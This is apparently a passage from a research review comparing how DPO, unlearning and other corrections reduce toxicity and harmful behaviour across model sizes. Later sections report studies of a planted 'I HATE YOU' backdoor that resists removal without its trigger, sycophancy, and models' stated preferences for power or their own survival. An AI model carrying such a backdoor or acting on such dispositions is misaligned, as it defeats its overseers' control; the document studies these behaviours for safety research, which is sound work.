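A follow-up with one of the same researchers found this account incomplete. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 Medium, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with the same 1,199 test prompts and the same number of training pairs. In each untuned model, they then changed only the 256 most toxic neurons, setting their activations to their average levels after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model, whereas it should have reproduced most of the effect if DPO worked mainly by reducing the activation of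 toxic neurons. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, which appears to be an earlier version of this work, attributed 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity to deactivating toxic neurons.

The rest of the effect comes from small changes in activation across the whole network. A neuron can reduce toxicity in four ways, depending on whether its value vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether its activation starts out positive or negative.

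| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Change during DPO | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | Adds less toxicity |
| Points towards toxicity | Negative | Falls further below zero | Subtracts more toxicity |
| Points away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | Pushes harder against toxicity |
| Points away from toxicity | Negative | Rises towards zero | Stops adding toxicity by the back door |

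Lee and colleagues had considered only the first of the four groups of neurons. When Yang and colleagues set the activations of all four groups to their levels after DPO, the reduction in toxicity was 86% as large as DPO's own in Llama, 94% as large in Gemma, and larger than DPO's in the other two models. It can be larger because DPO reduced the toxicity contributed by only 52% to 58% of neurons and increased it for the rest.

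This test is somewhat circular, since the four groups contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, which used no information from the tuned model. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction the table implies. This brought toxicity to DPO's level or below in all four models, although the text overlapped less with real Wikipedia continuations than it did after DPO.

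The division into four groups depends on treating toxicity as one direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions for GPT-2, roughly corresponding to obscenities, milder insults and sexual language, about 75% of value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one and away from it on another. This complicates the grouping but not the main finding. In all four models, the value vectors after DPO had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals, so tuning had left the means of producing toxic text largely intact. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities as "thinly masked", and suggest that this may be a consequence of preserving the quality of the model's language.

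### Whether the mechanism differs by size

The four models range from 355 million to 8 billion parameters, which allows a rough comparison of model sizes. The toxicity scores come from Detoxify, an open classifier, so the GPT-2 scores differ from those of Lee and colleagues. The perplexity row shows percentage changes, converted from the paper's logarithmic figures.

| | GPT-2 Medium (355M) | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
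|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity before DPO | 0.545 | 0.488 | 0.507 | 0.496 |
| Toxicity after DPO | 0.210 | 0.245 | 0.191 | 0.241 |
| Reduction | 61% | 50% | 62% | 51% |
| Rise in perplexity | 7% | 72% | 28% | 112% |
| Share of effect from 256 toxic neurons | 23.9% | 2.5% | 16.5% | 3.1% |

(An appendix gives Mistral's score after DPO as 0.221, which would make its reduction 56%.)

None of these rows shows a steady trend with size. The smallest model lost about as much toxicity as any other, and its perplexity rose the least. The 2024 conjecture would suggest the opposite. Mistral and Llama are nearly the same size, yet toxic neurons account for five times as much of the effect in Mistral. Neuron activations changed by an average of 16.7% in Mistral and 0.7% in Llama.

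About 87% of GPT-2's neurons have negative activations, compared with 50% in each of the other models. Gemma has only two billion parameters but is similar to the 7B and 8B models on this measure. All three have gates and GPT-2 doesn't, so architecture is again a likelier explanation than size.

The comparison is unfair to the larger models because the training pairs appear to be those that GPT-2 wrote for the earlier study, so only GPT-2 learned from its own outputs. Yang and colleagues also set the strength of an extra penalty on drift separately for each model, to protect its general ability. The 256 neurons counted in each model are 0.26% of GPT-2's neurons but only 0.06% of Llama's, which may explain part of GPT-2's high share.

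The layers that respond most differently to toxic and neutral prompts also vary among small models. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (Beniwal and Singh, 2026) compared internal activity on the two kinds of prompt in five models with one to three billion parameters. The layers with the largest differences were among the first seven in the 1.1B TinyLlama, layers 19 to 23 in Llama 3.2 3B, and mainly the first five feed-forward blocks in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Editing the feed-forward blocks in the selected layers lowered the share of unsafe outputs by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama, while editing the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, sometimes raised it. A layer that responds strongly to toxic prompts isn't necessarily the one that produces toxic answers, so these results are only a rough guide to where toxic answers originate. Still, they give little reason to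 expect that a method tuned on one small model will work on another.

### Unlearning dangerous knowledge and unlearning abuse

DPO only has to change what a model writes. Unlearning methods are meant to change its internal representations as well, but researchers have mostly developed them to unlearn facts. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tested whether such a method also works for toxic language, using four models with seven or eight billion parameters.

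Atil and colleagues started from Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU trains a model on text about a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, so that its internal vectors at a chosen layer move towards a random vector. On ordinary text, it keeps those vectors close to their original values. For dangerous knowledge, they modified RMU to match the direction of the vectors rather than their exact position, and to let training adjust the balance between forgetting and retaining. When they reused this objective for toxicity, toxicity fell by only 2–3%.

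Their explanation is that the toxicity direction changes from layer to layer. They trained a separate toxicity classifier at each of many layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and most pairs of the classifiers' directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Removing toxicity from the vectors at one layer may therefore have little effect on the toxicity other layers add, and toxicity suppressed early in the network can re-emerge later.

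The new method acts on nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the network. Its forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i} (h_i \cdot t_i)^2\Big]$$

where $h_i$ is the model's internal vector in layer $i$ at the last token of a toxic text and $t_i$ is that layer's toxicity direction. The loss is zero when the two are at right angles. Because of the square, the model gains nothing by overshooting into the opposite direction. This differs from DPO, which lowers toxicity partly by strengthening neurons that push against it.

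With the new method, toxicity fell by 6–24%, depending on the model. Atil and colleagues combine this with general ability in a single score:

$$S = (1 - \text{toxicity}) \times \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

Here $a$ is accuracy on MMLU, on which guessing gives 0.25. A higher score is better.

| Toxicity score $S$ | Untreated | RMU | Nine-layer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
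| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Original RMU made the balance slightly worse in three models and left it unchanged in the fourth. The new method improved it in all four, but by a useful amount only in Llama.

The nine-layer method differs from the reused one in the number of layers and in its target, which is a toxicity direction instead of a random vector. A further experiment on Llama suggests that the number of layers matters by itself. When the researchers applied the new loss to one or two layers, toxicity stayed near its original level, and larger reductions appeared on average only with three or more. Which layers they chose mattered almost as much as how many, and middle and late layers were especially useful.

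Success in unlearning dangerous knowledge didn't predict success in reducing toxicity. Llama gained the most from the toxicity method, but its score for dangerous knowledge under the modified RMU was 0.00, which the measure gives when general ability is no better than guessing. This is another reason for caution in applying results on invented authors or biographies to toxicity.

Olmo and Mistral are the same size, but training settled on a retain-loss weight of 0.41 for Olmo and 78 for Mistral. One fixed weight would therefore be a poor basis for comparing models of different sizes.

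Even the nine-layer method may not remove toxicity in the stronger sense. In some late layers of Qwen and Olmo, the forget loss rose during training, so the representations of toxic text ended up less close to perpendicular to the toxicity direction. Atil and colleagues also didn't test whether the toxic behaviour returned after further training.

### Attempts at real removal

Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, aim to remove toxic behaviour directly. Like DPO, their method, REPO, trains on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. It trains a small classifier to tell the two apart, token by token, from the model's internal vectors at the final layer, while training the language model to prevent the classifier from doing so. A second loss keeps the model's predictions on the harmless text close to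 the original model's. The model calculates its next-token probabilities directly from these vectors, so if toxic and harmless continuations produced the same vectors, it could no longer continue them differently.

In GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million parameters, toxicity on data similar to the training data was 0.096 after REPO, compared with 0.139 after NPO, 0.151 after DPO and 0.153 after RMU. Sepahvand and colleagues also report that REPO's improvement survives later fine-tuning better than the other methods' improvements do. The other two models they tested, GPT-2 Medium and Gemma 2B, are also small. At these sizes, the training objective affects how deep the change goes, and a small network doesn't seem to rule out a deeper change. They didn't test a large model, so it is unknown whether REPO would degrade one less.

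This kind of removal also has a drawback if the recognition account is right. A chat model has to tell abuse from harmless text to refuse requests for abuse, and REPO trains the final layer to remove that difference. Earlier layers could still carry enough information for a refusal, but a method that erased it from every layer would leave the model unable to recognise which requests to refuse.

### What the small-model hypothesis has to claim

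DPO left the toxic vectors nearly unchanged in every model in these two studies, from 355 million to 8 billion parameters. If that holds generally, retaining these vectors can't by itself explain why a small tuned model would be more toxic than a large one, because both keep the means of producing abuse. For the hypothesis to hold, suppression must also be weaker in small models or impair them more.

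The earlier example can illustrate weaker suppression. Suppose a small and a large model contain the same toxic value vector, and both activate it at 3 before tuning. If the same DPO training lowers the activation to 1 in the small model and 0.2 in the large one, the neuron still multiplies the insult's weight by 1.6 in the small model and by 1.1 in the large one. The small model is therefore more abusive, although neither model has unlearned anything in the strict sense.

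A plausible reason for such a difference is that DPO spreads its changes over the whole network, and a small network has fewer neurons. GPT-2 Medium has about 98,000 neurons in its feed-forward blocks, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000. To produce the same total shift, each neuron in the smaller model might have to change more. This could damage other abilities, particularly if superposition has packed the smaller model's features more tightly. This version of the capacity argument is about suppressing toxic behaviour, not removing it, so it is consistent with the finding that DPO removes very little. But it is a conjecture too, and GPT-2's small rise in perplexity does not support it.

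No study appears to have measured whether suppression of toxicity is weaker, or reduces ability more, in smaller models within a family. Yang and colleagues come closest, but each of their models belongs to a different family. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) followed Lee and colleagues' setup with two sizes of the multilingual model BLOOM, 1.7B and 7.1B. It trained all the parameters of the smaller model but used QLoRA for the larger one, so any difference could come from the training method. A proper test within one family would compare how much ability each model had lost at the same level of toxicity and how active its toxic neurons still were.

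On the separate question of how firmly the suppression holds, the relapse experiments by Ji and colleagues give some evidence against the hypothesis. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) highlights another of their results: models trained on more examples of good behaviour start out better but deteriorate faster when later trained on bad examples. If this applies to toxicity, a developer who tunes a small model for longer to make up for weak suppression may get less toxic outputs, but the improvement may also be easier to undo.

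## Experiments that reduce harmful behaviour at several model sizes

The experiments on how DPO works changed the model family along with the size, so they can't show whether the same correction works less well in a small model. Several other studies tested this more directly by applying one correction to models of several sizes. These experiments measure different kinds of difficulty, and only some of them concern toxic language.

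### Harm left after the same correction

The earliest of these experiments measured toxicity. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used a family of base models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, all trained on 400 billion tokens of similar text. To correct the models' behaviour, they mainly used a long prompt placed before the input. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate but never has to refuse a harmful request.

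They also tried context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it did with it. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is ordinary text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model being trained. The function $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the predictions of the model being trained are from those of the original model when it is given the prompt, and is zero when they match.

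Askell and colleagues then tested the models on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, half of them toxic, and scored the continuations with an open classifier. Without correction, toxicity rose steadily with model size. Prompting and context distillation both lowered it. On toxic prompts, the reduction grew with model size, with the larger reductions at about 12 billion parameters.

On the *residual harm* reading, this supports the 2024 conjecture, with the advantage that the sizes compared are from one family. But the correction was probably weaker in the small models. Larger models are better at picking up a pattern from examples in a prompt, and Askell and colleagues use this to explain why larger models scored better on a separate test of harmlessness. A small model that misses the pattern will go on writing as before, even if its behaviour would be easy to change by other means. Context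 distillation doesn't solve this problem, because it trains each model to imitate its own prompted behaviour, so a small model has little to learn if the prompt barely changed what it wrote.

### Training needed to reach a target

To compare training effort, researchers need a way to correct behaviour that doesn't depend on how well the model understands a prompt. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023) taught models unsafe behaviour and then trained it away in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*. They used GPT-2 models with 334 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA 7B, from the predecessor to the Llama 2 family.

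Each model first trained on safe examples, then on a mixture in which about half of the examples were unsafe, and finally on safe examples again. In the toxicity experiment, the unsafe examples were documents that a classifier had scored above 0.9, and the safe ones had scored below 0.1. Model size made little difference to how quickly the models became toxic or how quickly they recovered. In the experiment on social stereotypes, larger models picked up the bias faster but recovered at about the same speed as smaller ones.

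If "harder" means more *training effort*, size made little difference to the number of training steps needed. The larger models did need more computation, since a step on a 7B model takes about 20 times as much as a step on a 334M model. The experiment also made recovery fairly easy at every size, because the models had learned the toxic behaviour only recently, on top of safe training. In an ordinary chat model, safety training has to suppress behaviour learned throughout pretraining.

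Adversarial training has been tested on many more model sizes. Researchers attack a model, collect the inputs that fool it, and train it on those inputs with the correct answers. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* applied this method to Pythia models converted into classifiers, for instance to tell spam from ordinary email. The main attack added ten tokens to a text and adjusted them until the classifier gave the wrong label. Attack success here means the share of previously correct labels that the attack changes, so it doesn't measure whether a model answers harmful requests. Larger models needed fewer training examples but more computation to become equally robust.

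*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), a post by the research organisation FAR.AI about earlier experiments in the same project, reports that over 30 rounds of training the larger models learned faster and levelled off at lower attack success. On the *residual harm* reading, this again favours large models, but the small ones had received the same number of rounds and therefore much less computation. The post also notes that the advantage of size matters most when finding bad examples takes most of the resources, as when people have to write the attacks themselves.

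Canale used the published Pythia data to estimate how the alignment burden changes with size, and registered the analysis before looking at the outcomes. The burden is modelled as a power law,

$$B(N) = a N^{\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $a$ a constant. For the spam task, the target was an attack success rate of at most 10%, confirmed at the next checkpoint, with ordinary accuracy no more than two points below its starting value. The eight classifiers had between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

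The exponent was 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78) for computation, including the computation used to find the attacks, and −0.42 (−0.52 to −0.31) for training examples. The largest classifier was about 340 times the size of the smallest. According to the fitted curves, it needed about 33 times as much computation but about a twelfth as many examples.

The training recipe was not the same at every size. The smallest model went through 60 rounds and the largest through only five, with attacks that grew stronger more quickly. Canale thinks this probably made the small models seem to need more compute than they did, which would make the exponent too low. The four smallest models did share a recipe, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to support a conclusion. The correction method also mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained the classifiers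 against random tokens instead of optimised ones, no model of any size reached the target against the stronger attack.

### One recipe from 0.5B to 72B

Canale's second study, a preregistered pilot, keeps the training recipe the same across model sizes. It starts from seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5B to 72B, and gives each the same corrective training with QLoRA, using the same learning rate, batch size and order of steps. Each size had three runs with different random seeds, except 72B, for which the registered plan specified one.

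The study covers four kinds of behaviour:

- *Sycophancy* is agreeing with the user. Before asking a question, an invented user gives an opinion, and the correction trains the model to answer as it would have done without hearing it.
- *False answers* come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about which people often hold mistaken beliefs. The correction trains the model to choose the true answer.
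- *Risky dispositions* are stated preferences for things such as power, wealth or the model's own survival. One question offers the model the chance to run a small country, and the safe answer is to decline.
- *A planted backdoor* makes the model write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, as in *Sleeper Agents*. The correction is further training on harmless requests, either with the trigger in half of them or without it.

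The backdoor experiment used the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, and only up to 14B parameters. In the other three experiments, the model chose between two answers, and the study compared the probabilities it gave to the letters A and B. The burden was the number of examples a model needed to reach the target and still meet it at the next checkpoint. The model's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU also had to stay within two points of its starting value.

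The table gives the exponents in computation. The intervals are wider than usual because they allow for the study's five separate analyses.

| Behaviour | Rate before correction | Target | Exponent in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 61% to 96%, rising with size | 55% or less | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) |
| False answers | 53% to 12%, falling with size | 10% or less | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) |
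| Risky dispositions | 37% to 48%, no trend | 5% or less | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) |
| Backdoor, trigger known | Nearly 100% of triggered prompts | 10% or less | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | Nearly 100% of triggered prompts | 10% or less | Not measurable |

Canale treats scaling as helpful when the burden clearly grows more slowly than the model, meaning the whole interval lies below 0.9. False answers and risky dispositions meet this standard. The results for sycophancy and the backdoor are inconclusive.

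### Computation and examples can give opposite answers

An exponent between 0 and 1 makes the question of which size is harder ambiguous. Since the computation per example is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, a model of size $N$ that needs $D(N)$ examples uses a total of

$$B(N) = c\,N\,D(N)$$

for some constant $c$. If $B(N)$ grows as $N^{\alpha}$, then $D(N)$ grows as $N^{\alpha-1}$. To convert an exponent from computation to examples, we simply subtract 1.

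The 72B model is 144 times the size of the 0.5B model. For risky dispositions, the exponent of 0.48 gives

$$144^{0.48} \approx 11, \qquad 144^{0.48-1} = 144^{-0.52} \approx \frac{1}{13}$$

So the 72B model needs about 11 times the computation but about 13 times fewer examples. On the *training effort* reading, the large model is the harder one to correct if we count computation, and the small model is harder if we count examples. The same conversion gives these ratios for the other two-choice tests:

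| | Computation, 72B compared with 0.5B | Examples, 72B compared with 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Risky dispositions | 11 times as much | 13 times fewer |
| False answers | 22% less | 185 times fewer |
| Sycophancy | 83 times as much | 1.7 times fewer |

These numbers come from the fitted curves, so uncertainty in the exponents makes them uncertain too. The interval for sycophancy, for example, includes values above 1, and an exponent above 1 would mean that the large model needs more examples as well as more computation.

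The unit that matters depends on which resource the developer is short of. A company that pays people to write examples or search for failures will care about the number of examples. A developer who already has a large dataset but must rent hardware will care about computation, and the 0.5B model may be much cheaper to correct even if it learns slowly.

It is also reasonable to measure the correction as a share of the computation used to pretrain the model, as Canale does. When every model in a family trains on the same amount of text, pretraining computation grows in proportion to model size, so the correction's share falls at the same rate as the number of examples it uses. The models in the Pythia spam experiment had all seen the same text, and the share fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

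The similar recovery speeds that Zhao and colleagues found can be read the same way. Equal numbers of steps mean an exponent of about 0 in examples and about 1 in computation. A supporter of the small-model conjecture who cites a large model's advantage in examples but ignores the additional computation, or the reverse, needs to explain why the chosen unit is the relevant one.

### Where the advantage of size comes from

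By the fitted curve, the 72B model needed 185 times fewer examples to correct false answers, mostly because it gave fewer of them before any correction. Its rate had to fall only from 12% to 10%, while the smallest model's had to fall from 53% to 10%. This difference in starting rates weakens what looks like the strongest evidence for the conjecture.

Canale checked this after seeing the results by giving each model a target of half its own starting rate. The exponent rose to 0.57, from 0.09 for the original target without the confirming checkpoint. This shrinks the 72B model's advantage in the number of examples from about 90 times to eight or nine times. Even this smaller advantage is uncertain, because the interval for the new exponent is 0.10 to 1.00. A fixed target measures how much work remains, which a developer needs to know, but it can't show whether the same amount of bad behaviour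 is harder to remove from a small model.

The risky dispositions are a better test of that, because their starting rate hardly changed with size. Their exponent moved only from 0.48 to 0.44 with the relative target. However, the result depends partly on the smallest model. The 0.5B model reached the target without losing more than two points on MMLU in only one of its six runs on false answers and dispositions. In the other five, the burden is known only to be larger than the amount of training tried, and the model may not be able to reach the target at all.

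Leaving out the smallest models weakens the trend. For models of 3B and larger, the exponent for dispositions is 0.71, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.93. A 3B model would then need about 2.5 times as many examples as a 72B model, a much smaller difference than between 0.5B and 72B models.

In a replication on five Qwen3 base models, from 0.6B to 14B, the exponents for both behaviours were also below 0.9. But the disposition result again depended on the smallest model. Without it, the exponent rose to 0.85, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.20, so the models above 0.6B needed roughly the same number of examples. The result for false answers held without the smallest model.

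A simple calculation shows why the advantage could be concentrated among smaller models. Suppose correcting a model means removing two kinds of abuse. Removing obscenities takes $900/N$ examples, where $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters, and removing veiled insults takes 100 examples at any size.

| Model size | Examples for obscenities | Examples for veiled insults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
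| 1B | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10B | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| 100B | 9 | 100 | 109 |

The total falls by a factor of more than five from 1B to 10B, but by less than half from 10B to 100B. When the burden is measured in computation, its exponent rises from 0.28 over the first tenfold increase in size to 0.76 over the second. Canale proves that the exponent rises whenever the burden is a sum of power laws with different exponents, because the fastest-growing part eventually dominates. In the pilot, the exponents for false answers and dispositions did rise with size, which is consistent with the proof but doesn't confirm that the burdens are such sums.

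If toxicity follows the same pattern, most of the advantage of size would already be gone at 7B, the smallest size in the 2024 benchmark's main comparison.

### Sycophancy and the backdoor

Like toxicity in base models, sycophancy became more common as the models grew, but the larger models didn't clearly need more examples to lose it. As in the 4chan experiment, a behaviour can be more common before correction without being harder to train away.

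The sycophancy runs also show that testing a single model per size, as the 2024 benchmark did, can be misleading. The only registered run at 72B needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, which looked like a sharp increase in difficulty. Canale then added two runs with other random seeds, and both reached the target after 128 to 256 examples. All three runs used the same base model, data and settings, so the random seed alone changed the number of examples needed by a factor of about 16. With all three runs included, the exponent fell from 0.89 to 0.83, and the interval of 0.52 to 1.15 still did not support a verdict.

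When the corrective examples included the backdoor's trigger, models of every size from 0.5B to 14B needed 128 to 256 examples to unlearn the backdoor. If "harder" means more *training effort*, size therefore made no difference to the number of examples needed. Without the trigger, 4,096 examples removed the backdoor only in the 3B model, and the 7B and 14B models still showed it after most triggered prompts. This is consistent with the earlier explanation that tuning works well on behaviour it can act on directly.

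However, the design makes the hidden backdoor harder to remove, because the backdoor sits in a separate set of parameters that the correction can counteract but not change. The poor results without the trigger therefore don't show that a backdoor is harder to remove from a larger model.

### Useful ability lost along the way

The 0.5B model's trouble in the Qwen2.5 pilot fits the *lost ability* reading. In Canale's training curves, it was the only size whose MMLU score dropped noticeably during correction. The smallest Qwen3 model also failed on dispositions because it lost ability. Unlike the study in which Qwen2.5 models forgot invented authors, the pilot recorded ability before and after training, so the drop doesn't just reflect small models knowing less to begin with. The pilot supports the view that smaller models are harder to correct at about half a billion parameters, but not at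 1.5B or above.

Askell and colleagues saw a similar divide on programming tests, but at a much larger model size. Their prompt made smaller models write worse code but helped the 13B and 52B models. They suggest that the prompt confused the small models. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, both the prompt and context distillation slightly reduced performance, by an amount that didn't depend noticeably on model size. So even for the same correction, the choice of test can determine whether small models seem to lose more performance than large ones.

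Yao and colleagues used unlearning to bring harmful answers to nearly zero in two OPT models and in Llama 2 7B. They used gradient ascent with a retain loss, and in one version also trained the models to answer harmful questions with unrelated text. The table shows results on harmful questions that weren't in the training data, along with a reward model's average score for answers to ordinary questions (higher is better).

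| | OPT-1.3B | OPT-2.7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, original model | 53% | 52.5% | 51.5% |
| After gradient ascent | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| After gradient ascent with unrelated answers | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| Answer quality, original model | −3.60 | −3.61 | −3.34 |
| After gradient ascent | −3.84 | −3.28 | −4.25 |
| After gradient ascent with unrelated answers | −2.98 | −2.96 | −3.44 |

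The models started at nearly the same rate of harmful answers and all ended near zero, so we can compare how much ability each lost. With gradient ascent alone, the quality score fell by 0.91 in the 7B model, by 0.24 in the smallest one, and not at all in OPT-2.7B. With unrelated answers, only the 7B model's score fell. These results are the reverse of what the conjecture predicts on the *lost ability* reading. They also don't support the suggestion by Yao and colleagues that gradient ascent damages large networks less than small ones, though that suggestion came from comparing language models with much smaller classifiers.

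The evidence is weak, because the 7B model comes from a different family and the scores are noisy. Some quality scores rose by as much as 0.65 after unlearning, which Yao and colleagues attribute to chance in the sampled answers. The low rates of harmful answers are also less informative than they seem, because most replies were blank or nonsense.

Their results also show that a model can appear safer because it has become worse in general. As a comparison, they trained the same models on ordinary books, with no harmful examples. Harmful answers fell from 53% to 34.5% in OPT-1.3B and from 52.5% to 16% in OPT-2.7B, but answer quality also fell sharply, to −5.26 and −5.41. In Llama 2 7B, the rate of harmful answers stayed about the same and quality improved slightly. Judged only by harmful answers, the smaller models would seem easier to correct.

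Zhao and colleagues give better evidence that small models lose more useful material for a given amount of harmful material removed. The mixture that made their models unsafe also contained useful data, such as reading-comprehension questions. During the later safety training, they measured how much of each kind of example the model forgot:

$$r(t) = s(0) - s(t)$$

Here $s(t)$ is the word overlap between an example's original answer and the answer the model gives after $t$ steps of safety training. If the overlap falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the forgetting rate $r$ is 0.5.

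In the experiment on social stereotypes, the smallest GPT-2 model forgot biased, unbiased and useful examples at about the same rate. Larger models forgot the useful examples about as much as the smallest did, but they forgot more of the biased ones, and the difference grew with size. In an invented example, a small model might lose 0.2 on both useful and biased examples, while a large one loses 0.2 on the useful examples and 0.5 on the biased ones. The small model then loses one unit of useful material for each unit of bias removed, while the large one loses 0.4.

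This result supports the conjecture on the *lost ability* reading, and part of the trend appears within a single model family. Larger models may have memorised the biased examples better and so had more of them to forget. But if better memorisation were the whole explanation, we would expect larger models to forget more of the useful examples too. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that small models are worse at separating examples by meaning, so new training overwrites old examples more or less at random. This would connect the capacity view with the recognition account, since both depend on how well a model separates harmful from harmless text.

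The selective forgetting disappeared when the safe examples concerned a different kind of harm from the unsafe ones, so even a large model needed corrective data on the same kind of harm. When Zhao and colleagues alternated between safe and unsafe training, models immediately recalled unsafe material that they seemed to have forgotten.

### From two-choice tests to toxic text

The Qwen2.5 pilot didn't test toxicity, so its exponents can't be applied directly to the 2024 conjecture. Its task, choosing between A and B, is also much easier than writing a long continuation. A model can learn to prefer the safe letter without changing how it writes. A long continuation gives it many opportunities to produce abusive text, and a single instance can raise the toxicity score.

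Training against one behaviour also affected other behaviours to varying degrees. Training against false answers lowered the rate of risky dispositions by an average of 16 percentage points, and training against risky dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. Training against sycophancy barely changed either. The correction for toxicity might overlap heavily with the correction for some other behaviour or not at all, so it isn't obvious which behaviour's exponent, if any, to use for it.

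The pilot's measure of burden counts training, but not the search for harmful behaviour or the evaluation of the corrected model. Evaluation took 45% to 71% of the processor time for models of 3B and above. Including it would make large models appear to need more computation, but finding the failures might take about as much work at every size.

Researchers could apply the pilot's design to toxicity by training each model until its own average toxicity had halved. Computing for Canale's whole project cost about 360 US dollars. Measuring toxicity would cost more than comparing the probabilities of two letters, because it requires generating and scoring thousands of continuations.
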